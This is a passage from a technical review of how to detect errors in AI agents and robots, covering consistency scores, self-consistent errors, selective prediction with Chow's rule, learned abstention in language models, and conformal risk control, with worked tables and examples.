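The correct agent's region omits three states in the matching set because the agent moves down from the top row, which is just as good. Omitting matching states may therefore be harmless, but a region that extends beyond the matching set contains errors. The always-left robot has the largest possible region, yet it is wrong in 13 of its 22 states.

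A tester who doesn't know the task can easily misread a small region. In MiniGrid, Elashkin and Grumberg found that the agent's decision to move forward held across 16 states around one starting state but only two around another. They interpret the two-state region as a sign of a brittle policy, but a three-state region in Taxi as a sign of precision. Both readings are plausible, but they depend on considering what moving forward and picking up a passenger require.

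A more informative experiment would measure the half-trained agent's region in all 404 reachable states of Taxi and calculate the AUROC for that one policy. This would be easy to run, because a computer can work out the best actions in every state. Elashkin and Grumberg looked at selected states because they wanted to explain individual decisions.

### Repeated runs as a failure signal

The best evidence about a single model's decisions again comes from repeated runs of language-model agents, not from neighboring states. In the study where four agents answered 200 questions ten times each, Mehta also tested how well consistency predicted which questions an agent would get wrong. (Consistent questions are again those with at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent ones are those with four or more.)

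| Model | Accuracy overall | On consistent questions | On inconsistent questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.619 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.688 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.775 |

Consistency helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers for all four models. The AUROCs are probably slightly inflated, because Mehta reports the best of several consistency measures for each model. Consistency also outperformed self-reported confidence. When three of the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the ratings had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency on the same questions.

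Across the four models, consistency was less useful for detecting errors as accuracy rose. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but one is plausible because improvement may first remove the errors a model makes only some of the time and leave those it makes every time. An undated summary of agent tests from Princeton University reports a related pattern for stated confidence. Recent models' confidence matches their accuracy better, but the models have hardly improved at distinguishing tasks they will solve from tasks they won't.

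Question difficulty explains part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. Mehta estimated difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models and compared questions of similar difficulty. Among the 132 easiest questions, consistency was associated with accuracy that was 16.5 points higher for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but 0.5 points lower for Claude. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the correlation remained clear for Gemini, shrank to 0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

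A score that detects difficulty would help an engineer who can't see which junctions are hard. But it doesn't help in choosing between two equally hard junctions, and on the hardest questions it can make wrong answers look reliable. On the 36 hardest, Mehta found 61 cases in which a model was consistent, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30 percent of those 52 were correct answers in a different wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 real errors among the 61 consistent answers.

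The AUROCs above come from comparing the final answers or whole action sequences of complete runs. Agreement on the second action alone gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60, close to guessing. The engineer's 50 queries also compare single actions, so this result is discouraging for that test.

### Errors that never waver

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error that an average AUROC combines. They collected questions that a language model had answered wrongly and had it answer each one 15 more times, with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. They then tested a detector that uses entropy to measure how much the answers vary in meaning.

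The detector's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors, it was between 0.36 and 0.54. These low scores almost follow from the definition, because an error that doesn't vary between samples can't look more uncertain than a correct answer. It can look less uncertain, since correct answers sometimes vary, which is how the AUROC can fall below 0.5.

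Tan and colleagues' more important finding is that larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or even slightly more. The share of wrong answers that are stable, w, therefore grew with model size. They tested nine models from 2024 with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Newer models may behave differently, but the pattern fits Mehta's results.

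A different model can catch some self-consistent errors, which resampling the first model cannot reveal because it keeps giving the same wrong answer. A larger model from another company consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where one 14-billion-parameter model made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the answering model's internal activity, then added a detector based on a second model's activity while it processed the same answer. In one test, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879.

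Another approach is to ask about related facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes a score for language models called neighbor-consistency belief. The score is the share of correct answers to the original question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares of correct answers to its neighbors. It differs from the engineer's test because someone must know all the correct answers in advance, so it measures accuracy in a neighborhood and not just agreement.

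### A stable decision that is right half the time

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have reached an answer. In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) looked for signs that an answer was final and the model could safely be stopped. They tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on multiple-choice questions in 13 non-mathematical subjects. One of their rules accepted an answer once the model's behavior had settled on it. The rule passed its first test, but in a replication it accepted 16 correct answers and 15 wrong ones.

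With only 31 answers, the true share correct could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent. In later tests, the same model got 1,019 of 2,048 questions right (about 50 percent) without any filter, so the replication gives no evidence that settled answers were better than average.

Qi and Jiang also tested stability inside the network. They briefly switched off 128 internal units that make the model more likely to keep writing, and measured how much its tendency to stop increased. They then subtracted the effect of switching off the same number of random units. A large difference suggests that the model's answer has stabilized, but the difference predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.502, almost exactly what guessing would give.

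In the replication, the leading answer also survived the intervention in every case that qualified for the test, whether it was right or wrong, so s and w were both 100 percent, as with the robot that always turns left. The margin between the chosen answer and the runner-up distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stability did, but its AUROC was still a modest 0.665.

In a test on mathematics problems, by contrast, a similar rule accepted 86 answers from a larger model and all were correct, although the model was right in 84 percent of its attempts overall. The model, the subject and the thresholds all differed, so we can't say which of them made stability informative. Qi and Jiang warn against using the response to verify answers.

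### Robots with scattered plans and unfamiliar views

Robot experiments bring us back to physical actions, though most of these robots learned by imitating demonstrations and not from rewards. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, studied policies that plan several movements at a time and choose randomly among possible plans. They combined two warning signs:

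- **Scattered plans.** They draw many plans for the same observation and calculate the entropy of the movements. They prefer entropy to variance because a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side. Two very different plans can both be correct, and entropy stays fairly low if all the plans fall into a few clear groups.
- **Unfamiliar observations.** One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, using only observations from successful runs. When the robot sees something new, the two networks' outputs diverge.

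They used 50 successful runs in simulation, or 10 on real robots, to set a threshold for each sign, and raised an alarm only if both signs exceeded their thresholds. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Scattered plans only | Unfamiliar observations only | Both required |
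|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Scattered plans were the better predictor on average. Adding unfamiliarity improved the average by 0.04, but nearly all of that gain came from the chair task, and it made almost no difference in the three simulated tasks.

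Each sign on its own raises false alarms, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar view and its plans may scatter briefly during a successful run. An alarm that required both signs caught 91 percent of failures and interrupted 35 percent of successes. With the same type of threshold, an alarm that either sign could trigger caught every failure but interrupted 95 percent of successes.

Waiting for both signs delays the alarm. On average, the combined alarm came 30 percent of the way through the maximum length of a run, compared with 18 percent for unfamiliarity alone. In a task like CoinRun, where a bad jump can't be undone, a more accurate alarm could easily come too late.

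The results are probably somewhat better than a new user should expect, because Römer and colleagues chose some settings by their performance on the same five tasks. They also provoked failures by changing the size, shape or position of objects, which favors a detector of unfamiliar observations. A robot that has learned to take the wrong turn at a familiar junction would show neither sign.

Other detectors compare the plans a robot makes at successive moments. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds up the differences between the overlapping parts of consecutive plans, and the total grows faster when the robot is failing. *ActProbe* (2026) combines a similar measure with the size of the planned movements, without sampling extra plans. Römer and colleagues object that a running total also grows because failed runs last longer, so it may reveal a failure only after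 the robot has been failing for a long time.

In *SAFE* (2025), generating ten plans instead of one to check their consistency made two robot policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. Consistency among sampled plans was sometimes the best predictor on new tasks, but on average, detectors that used the policy's internal features outperformed the best alternative by 4 to 5 percent on new tasks in simulation.

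Consistency can also be high because little in the scene is changing. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) examined robot models that predict both their next actions and what the camera will see, and scored how well the two predictions fit together. Successful runs usually scored higher than failed ones, but on some tasks, such as turning on a faucet, failed runs scored higher. In many of those failures, the model predicted an almost motionless scene, which was accurate because the robot made little progress and hardly anything moved.

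### When the score carries information

A consistency score helps detect mistakes that come from an agent behaving inconsistently across nearby states, but it is little help in detecting mistakes that come from a fixed false belief, such as a wrong idea of where a parcel belongs.

The consistency score is also more useful when an agent faces a mix of easy and hard decisions, because much of what it detects is difficulty. Once an agent has mastered the easy cases, its remaining mistakes may be mainly ones it makes consistently across nearby states. Improving the agent can therefore make its consistency less informative even as its accuracy rises, so engineers should retest the score after every round of training.

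The neighborhood used to test consistency also has to suit the task. Ng and colleagues' results with erased patches and standard image alterations suggest that the choice of neighborhood can matter as much as the choice of consistency score.

The engineer can't tell from the agent's matching answers whether any of these conditions holds. To find out, the engineer has to check a sample of the agent's decisions against the truth, and the sample needs to contain enough mistakes. If the engineer checked 100 junctions, found 20 wrong turns and measured an AUROC of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.8. If the agent were wrong only once in 100 decisions, the engineer would need about 2,000 checks to find 20 mistakes.

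## Selective prediction: acting only when the score is high

An engineer who has checked a sample of the robot's decisions can use the consistency score as a filter. The robot acts when the score is high and otherwise abstains by stopping, switching to a safe fallback or asking for help. Researchers call this selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. Even a score that catches only some mistakes can make the remaining decisions much safer.

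### Risk and coverage

Suppose the engineer checks 1,000 decisions and groups them by how many of the 50 altered states led to the same action. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the robot acts only on decisions in that group and the groups above it.

| Agreement | Decisions | Wrong | Error rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 500 | 10 | 2% | 50% | 2% |
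| Partial | 300 | 30 | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| Low | 200 | 60 | 30% | 100% | 10% |

Coverage is the share of decisions on which the robot acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those decisions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how far one can lower the risk without giving up too much coverage. Plotting risk against coverage gives a *risk–coverage curve*. If the robot abstained at random, the curve would be flat at 10 percent risk.

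The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. In the example it is 3.7 percent. Random abstention would give 10 percent, and a score that ranked every correct decision above every wrong one would give 0.5 percent.

A fair comparison of two systems requires the same coverage for both. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5 percent of questions and is right on 99 percent of them, and another that answers 80 percent and is right on 90 percent of them. The first has lower risk, but the second might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

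### Chow's rule

The curve shows the available combinations of risk and coverage, but choosing among them requires knowing how heavily to penalize mistakes and abstentions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for choosing. Let the penalty be 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct action and c for an abstention. The expected penalty for acting is then the probability of a mistake, so the robot should act if that probability is below c and abstain if it is above c.

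Suppose c is 0.15, so that six or seven abstentions cost about as much as one mistake. The costs for all 1,000 decisions are:

| Robot acts on | Cost of mistakes | Cost of abstentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Full agreement | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Full and partial agreement | 40 | 30 | **70** |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The robot should act when agreement is full or partial and abstain when it is low. The rule compares c with each group's error rate separately. In the low-agreement group the error rate is 30 percent, so abstaining there prevents 60 mistakes and incurs a penalty equal to 30 mistakes. Comparing c with the overall error rate of 10 percent would wrongly suggest always acting.

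The best choice depends on c. The robot should act only on full agreement if c is between 0.02 and 0.10, and it should always act if c is above 0.30.

Some engineers can't say how bad abstaining is compared with a mistake. They could instead set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both versions lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, acting wherever the probability of a mistake is below some cutoff. Decisions exactly at the cutoff may need a random draw to settle whether to act. To reach a risk of 4 percent, our robot would act on all the full-agreement decisions and a random five ninths of the partial-agreement ones, for about 667 decisions with 27 mistakes.

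The error rates in the example come from a sample, so the true rates may be higher. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for choosing the threshold so that the true error rate stays below a chosen level with high probability.

### The score only has to rank decisions

In the example, agreement of 50 out of 50 means a 98 percent chance of being right, not 100 percent. Only the order of the scores matters, as with the misleading but useful confidence score that Plaut imagined, so the engineer could relabel the three groups A, B and C without changing the curve. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score *proper* if it ranks cases by their true expected losses. Chow's rule needs actual error rates, but the engineer can get those by counting the mistakes in each group.

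The example assumes a fairly good ranking, with an AUROC of 0.79, slightly above that of the best of the four language-model agents in Mehta's experiment. With a bad ranking, abstaining can raise the risk, as it would for an agent whose wrong actions are stable more often than its correct ones.

The same score can also mean different things for different actions. If a robot tends to turn left, full agreement on "left" is weaker evidence than full agreement on "right". *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The robot would then have one threshold for left turns and another for right turns.

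*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a better ranking can help. In its experiments, a language model answered factual questions with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. At 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and an abstention earns nothing, which is equivalent to our example with c = 0.15.

They first filtered the answers by the model's own estimate of whether each one was true, which they had converted into a probability using 500 checked questions. They then trained a separate selector on 8,000 checked answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and cut the error rate among the given answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. Changing the threshold of an ordinary score usually improves one of these figures and worsens the other, so the selector must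 have improved both by ranking the answers better.

But the selector did not transfer well. When Terven and colleagues applied it unchanged to another question set, NQ-Open, it scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question. A threshold chosen in one office building could fail in the same way in another.

### What changes when an agent abstains

Abstaining affects which situations a robot faces next, whereas a classifier that rejects an image moves on to the next one.

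If the robot abstains by waiting, its state may not change, in which case it computes the same low score again and waits forever. The fallback therefore has to change the state, for example by having the robot back up for a better view or call a person. If the robot always acted in the engineer's sample, the states that follow a fallback will differ from those in the sample, so the measured curve may no longer apply.

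Abstentions also add up over a task, as mistakes do. If a robot acted on 80 percent of its decisions and its abstentions were independent, it would complete a delivery of 20 decisions without interruption only 1.2 percent of the time. It would do so more often if the abstentions clustered in difficult places.

Abstaining can also do harm. Stopping in front of a fire exit during an evacuation could be worse than a wrong turn, while stopping in an empty corridor only wastes a little time. The penalty c for stopping therefore depends on the state. If c is 0.4, acting is better than stopping even when the action has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. Liaw and Plaut avoided this problem in their proof by assuming a fallback that always earns zero.

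Timing matters too. In CoinRun, an agent that abstains in mid-air after a bad jump still lands in the lava. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, address this problem for programs that recommend treatments. Deferring to a clinician too late can cause irreversible harm, and deferring too early wastes the clinician's time. At each step, their method compares two options:

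- **Act now:** follow the program's recommendation at this step, with the option of deferring later.
- **Defer now:** let the clinician decide this step, at a cost c, again with the option of deferring later.

The program defers if the probability that deferring now is better than acting now exceeds a threshold. To estimate this probability, Joshi and colleagues use records of earlier decisions to build many plausible models of how patients respond to treatment. They work backward from the last step, because the value of acting now depends on what the program will do later. If the threshold is 20 percent and deferring is better in 30 of 100 models, the program defers.

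This comparison accounts for long-term consequences, which an agreement score for a single state can't do. But it needs a good model of the environment and a reward that reflects the harms people care about.

### Disagreement among policies

The engineer's score measures whether one policy gives the same answer in many states. Another approach is to check whether all plausible policies give the same answer in a single state.

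Suppose left is the correct turn up to some point along a corridor and right is correct beyond it. Someone has confirmed that left is correct at 3 meters and right at 5 meters. All rules of this form that fit both checks agree up to 3 meters and from 5 meters onward, but they disagree in between, so the robot abstains there. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that this strategy never makes a mistake, provided that the true rule is among those considered. They also prove that no other strategy with this guarantee can have higher coverage.

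The engineer's test can give the opposite result. Suppose the robot's own policy switches from left to right at 4.5 meters. At 4 meters, all 50 queries within 10 centimeters produce "left", so local consistency is perfect. But a rule that switches at 3.5 meters fits the checked answers equally well and would send the robot right at 4 meters. Comparing policies reveals this uncertainty because it uses the checked answers, which play no part in measuring local consistency.

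Selective prediction lowers coverage because the agent sometimes abstains. If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of checked cases. With infinitely many rules, there may be no such guarantee. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which any strategy that is certain to avoid mistakes must always abstain.

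Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, adapt the idea to choosing between two treatments. Their data consist of past patients or customers, the treatment each one received and the outcome. Nobody knows what would have happened under the other treatment, so they estimate each policy's value by giving more weight to outcomes of treatments that were unlikely in that situation. Their algorithm works as follows:

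1. Split the data into two halves, and find the policy with the highest estimated value on the first half.
2. Collect all policies whose estimated value is nearly as high.
3. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. Choose the modified policy that scores highest on the second half.

An abstention has a value equal to the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. Under the same rule at the robot's junction, where left is worth 0.86 and right 0.84, abstaining with a bonus of 0.02 would be worth 0.87. Abstaining is worth more than the better option whenever the two options differ by less than 2p.

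Sawarni and colleagues measure regret as the value of the best policy that never abstains, minus the value of the policy their algorithm chose. With probability at least 1 − δ, this regret is at most a constant times

(d · log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p · n · κ²)

where n is the number of records, d measures how complex the policies can be, and κ is the smallest probability with which any person could have received either treatment. Leaving out logarithms, 100 times as much data makes this bound 100 times smaller. Without the bonus, the bound only shrinks by a factor of 10. The faster rate therefore depends on abstaining really being worth more than a coin toss.

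A practical variant uses an existing baseline policy instead of abstaining, then adopts the combined policy only if held-out data show an improvement with high confidence. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this variant improved on the baseline more often than the alternatives and kept its false approval rate at or below 5 percent. With 500 records or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better.

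The theory covers a single choice between two treatments, so it doesn't cover a robot that makes a series of decisions. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes reflect the real goal.

### Margins in the state description

Programs often simplify a problem by merging states that have the same best action. In the position paper *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions*, Tanwisuth and Leja (2025) object that this discards the margin by which the best action beats the others. For example, the robot goes left both at the junction, where the margin is 0.02, and at our test state on the office grid, where it is 0.154. Tanwisuth and Leja propose keeping the margin in the state's description and abstaining when it is small.

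This work leaves three problems open: how to compute margins efficiently when there are many actions, how to learn margins without the true rewards, and how to set the threshold when people disagree about how bad mistakes and abstentions are.

If the true margin is small, a wrong action loses little, so there is little to gain from abstaining. At the junction, a wrong turn loses only 0.02. Large losses happen when the true margin is large but the agent's estimate of it is wrong. A small estimated margin is a good reason to abstain only if the estimate is so uncertain that the true margin could be large.

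### Teaching the agent to abstain

Developers can also make abstaining one of the agent's actions and let it learn during training when to abstain. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models, which can answer a question or reply "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues gave a model a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. At −1, abstaining was no better than being wrong, and the model answered nearly every question. When they raised the reward for abstaining to −0.9 and retrained the model, coverage fell abruptly on all three question sets.

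Chow's rule explains part of this fall. With an abstention reward of R, answering is better if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + R)/2. At −0.9 this is 5 percent, so the model should decline questions on which it has almost no chance. As the reward rises further, the model should decline more and more questions. But its coverage hardly changed:

| Abstention reward | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Coverage, NQ | Coverage, PopQA | Coverage, TriviaQA |
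|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

On PopQA, a higher reward for abstaining led to slightly more answers. The reward is therefore better suited to turning abstention on or off than to adjusting how often the model abstains.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar tipping point. They predicted that a model would keep attempting answers if its success rate before training, multiplied by the reward for success, exceeded the reward for the safe response. On school mathematics, where 70 percent of their model's answers were right, this put the tipping point at an abstention reward of about 0.70 when a correct answer earns 1. They tested seven conditions, most of which rewarded an unchecked claim instead of an abstention. The model never gave up attempting in the runs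 where they predicted it would continue, but it did in many of the others. Its average success rate largely determined whether it kept trying at all, whereas Chow's rule decides case by case.

### Why learned abstention can collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Let P be the probability that the model answers a question. Any training signal that would change P contains the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, it therefore hardly learns from the rare answers it still gives. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, known as a KL anchor, which should pull the model back, but this pull contains the same factor and vanishes too.

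According to their analysis, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question scores worse on average than answering none.
- The decisions to answer different questions depend on a shared, limited internal signal, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.
- Abstaining is an action that competes with answering.

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 20 percent chance on the other half, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −4.5 for a mistake. Answering everything earns −1.475 per question on average, answering only the easy half earns 0.225, and answering nothing earns 0. A model that drifts from answering everything to answering nothing appears to improve steadily, because its average reward rises to zero. In simulations with these success rates and a strong signal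 of which questions were easy, the best policy answered 47 percent of questions, but the trained model answered none.

Che and colleagues observed the same collapse in a real language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions that it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. The collapse disappeared when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

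This explanation does not fully fit Zhang and colleagues' results. At an abstention reward of −0.9, abstaining on every question scores better than answering every question only if the model is right less than 5 percent of the time. Their model already answered more than half of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and its coverage on that dataset settled near 73 percent rather than near zero.

The arithmetic of the training algorithm may explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several responses to the same question (five in their case), subtracts the average reward and, in its standard form, divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses are wrong and one is an abstention. If abstaining earns −1, all five rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If it earns −0.9 or 0, the abstention gets a standardized score of 2 either way, because dividing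 by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. On questions the model always gets wrong, a tiny advantage for abstaining would therefore have as much effect as a large one. This explanation is a conjecture, but Che and colleagues demonstrate a closely related effect, in which the same division makes every penalty for mistakes act like a penalty of 1 when answers are rare.

Learned abstention sometimes works. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with a penalty for wrong answers. In one case, wrong answers fell from 48.4 to 7.8 percent of puzzles, while abstentions rose from 0 to 70.3 percent. Assuming the remaining responses were all correct, the error rate among answered puzzles fell from 48 to 26 percent, but the share of all puzzles solved fell from 52 to 22 percent.

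### Keeping the decision outside the agent

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove the abstain action from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Developers apply a threshold to this confidence only when they deploy the model. During training, each answer earns

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, and α is an extra reward for being right.

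Without that extra reward, the model could score higher by becoming less accurate. If it is right 30 percent of the time and reports 0.3, it scores 0.79 on average for confidence. If it is right only 10 percent of the time and reports 0.1, it scores 0.91, because its outcomes are easier to predict. With α at 2, the totals are 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 is enough to ensure this. In their experiments with the smaller model, this training raised coverage from 47 percent to about 80 percent and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent.

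Zhang and colleagues reached a similar recommendation by asking why abstention training sometimes helps. They compared a model trained to abstain with the original model, using a separate confidence score to make the original abstain equally often. For each model, about 84 percent of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The trained model had a lower error rate because its answers had improved, not because it was better at choosing when to abstain.

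They therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a separate confidence score afterwards. At equal coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the leading method of abstention training, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Terven and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their separate selector helped on TriviaQA, while training the model to abstain brought no consistent gain.

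These experiments tested language models on single questions, so they don't show how well the approach works for a robot. But a separate score has a practical advantage for any agent, because the engineer can raise the threshold near a staircase and lower it in an empty corridor without retraining the policy. An engineer who does retrain the policy still has to retest the score and its threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even as the answers improved.

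## Conformal risk control: turning a score into a guarantee

If the engineer's sample of checked decisions happens to contain few mistakes, a threshold based on it will be too permissive. *Conformal risk control* chooses the threshold to allow for this. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed the method from conformal prediction, a technique from the late 1990s that guarantees error rates without assuming that the underlying model is accurate.

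### Choosing the threshold

For the delivery robot, the procedure is:

1. Collect a calibration set of n past decisions that played no part in training the policy or the score.
2. Compute the score for each decision. Here it is the number of altered states, out of 50, in which the agent chose the same action.
3. Have someone who knows the building label each decision as right or wrong.
4. For every possible threshold, count the wrong decisions on which the robot would have acted. Call this number k.
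5. Choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the target error rate. If no threshold does, always abstain.
6. Deploy the robot with that threshold.

If some mistakes are worse than others, the sum of their losses replaces k, and the largest possible loss replaces the 1.

With 500 calibration decisions and a target of 5 percent, k + 1 can be at most 0.05 × 501 = 25.05, so the rule allows 24 errors. Suppose the robot is wrong in 90 of the 500 decisions, and the counts are as follows:

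| Matching answers required | Decisions acted on | Wrong among them (k) | (k + 1)/501 | Error rate among actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 9 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 49 | 260 | 17 | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| **48** | **300** | **24** | **4.99%** | **8.0%** |
| 47 | 330 | 31 | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| None | 500 | 90 | 18.2% | 18.0% |

The engineer sets the threshold at 48, and the robot acts on 60 percent of its decisions.

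A small calibration set can't support a strict target. Even if none of the n calibration decisions is an error, 1/(n + 1) must not exceed the target α. A target of 5 percent therefore requires at least 19 decisions, and a target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

### Why the formula adds one error

The guarantee concerns the robot's next decision, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The formula counts it in advance as a mistake.

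To see why this is enough, we can imagine someone who knows the outcomes of all 501 decisions, including the next one. This person picks the most permissive threshold at which the robot acts on at most 25 wrong decisions. The order of the decisions doesn't affect this choice. If the decisions are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, the next decision is equally likely to be any of the 501, so the chance that it is one of the mistakes the robot acts on is at most 25/501, or 4.99 percent.

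The engineer doesn't know the last outcome and assumes the worst, so the engineer's threshold is at least as strict as the one chosen with full knowledge. A stricter threshold only removes actions and can't add mistakes, so the 5 percent bound holds for the engineer's threshold too.

Decisions drawn independently from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), which refines the algorithm, adds that the trained model must stay fixed. Retraining the policy therefore requires a new calibration set.

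The bound is also an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, so a particular engineer's threshold may do worse than the target. If no two decisions have the same score, about 15 percent of engineers who calibrated on 500 decisions would end up with a true rate above 6 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran a test on medical images, where the target was to miss at most 10 percent of the diseased area. They recalibrated on 1,000 random splits of the data, and the miss rate averaged 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

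### Mistakes as a share of decisions or of actions

The robot in the table meets its 5 percent target although 8 percent of its actions are wrong. Conformal risk control limits mistakes as a share of all decisions, including those on which the robot abstains. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call this share the marginal risk and the error rate among actions the selective risk. The selective risk equals the marginal risk divided by the coverage, which is the share of decisions on which the robot acts. A marginal risk of 5 percent therefore permits a selective risk of 8.3 percent at 60 percent coverage and 50 percent at 10 percent coverage.

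Marginal risk is the natural measure for a fixed budget, such as the number of parcels an office can accept losing in a month. Bai and Jin warn that a system can stay within such a budget by acting on only a few cases, even if those are rather risky. Someone deciding whether to step aside for a moving robot cares instead about the selective risk.

The selective risk is harder to guarantee because a stricter threshold can increase it. If the robot acts on 100 decisions and 5 are wrong, a stricter threshold that removes 10 correct decisions raises the selective risk from 5 to 5.6 percent. The proof above does not apply here because it requires that a stricter threshold never increase the risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that ordinary conformal risk control avoids this problem by leaving the number of actions out of the formula.

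Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, rewrites the selective target as an average cost. With a 5 percent target, a correct action costs 0, an abstention 0.05 and a wrong action 1. The selective risk is at most 5 percent exactly when the average cost is at most 0.05. The guarantee then gets an extra error term:

selective risk ≤ α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1)

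K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of scores when any one decision is removed from the data. If K averages 3, a target of 5 percent with 500 calibration decisions guarantees a selective risk of at most 6.1 percent. Angelopoulos expects K to be small in practice because most scores rank cases reasonably well.

Other methods also target the selective risk. Bai and Jin control its expected value over a batch of new cases, counting the risk as zero when the batch has no actions. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to set how many candidate answers to return for each.

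### A robot guarantee that promises too much

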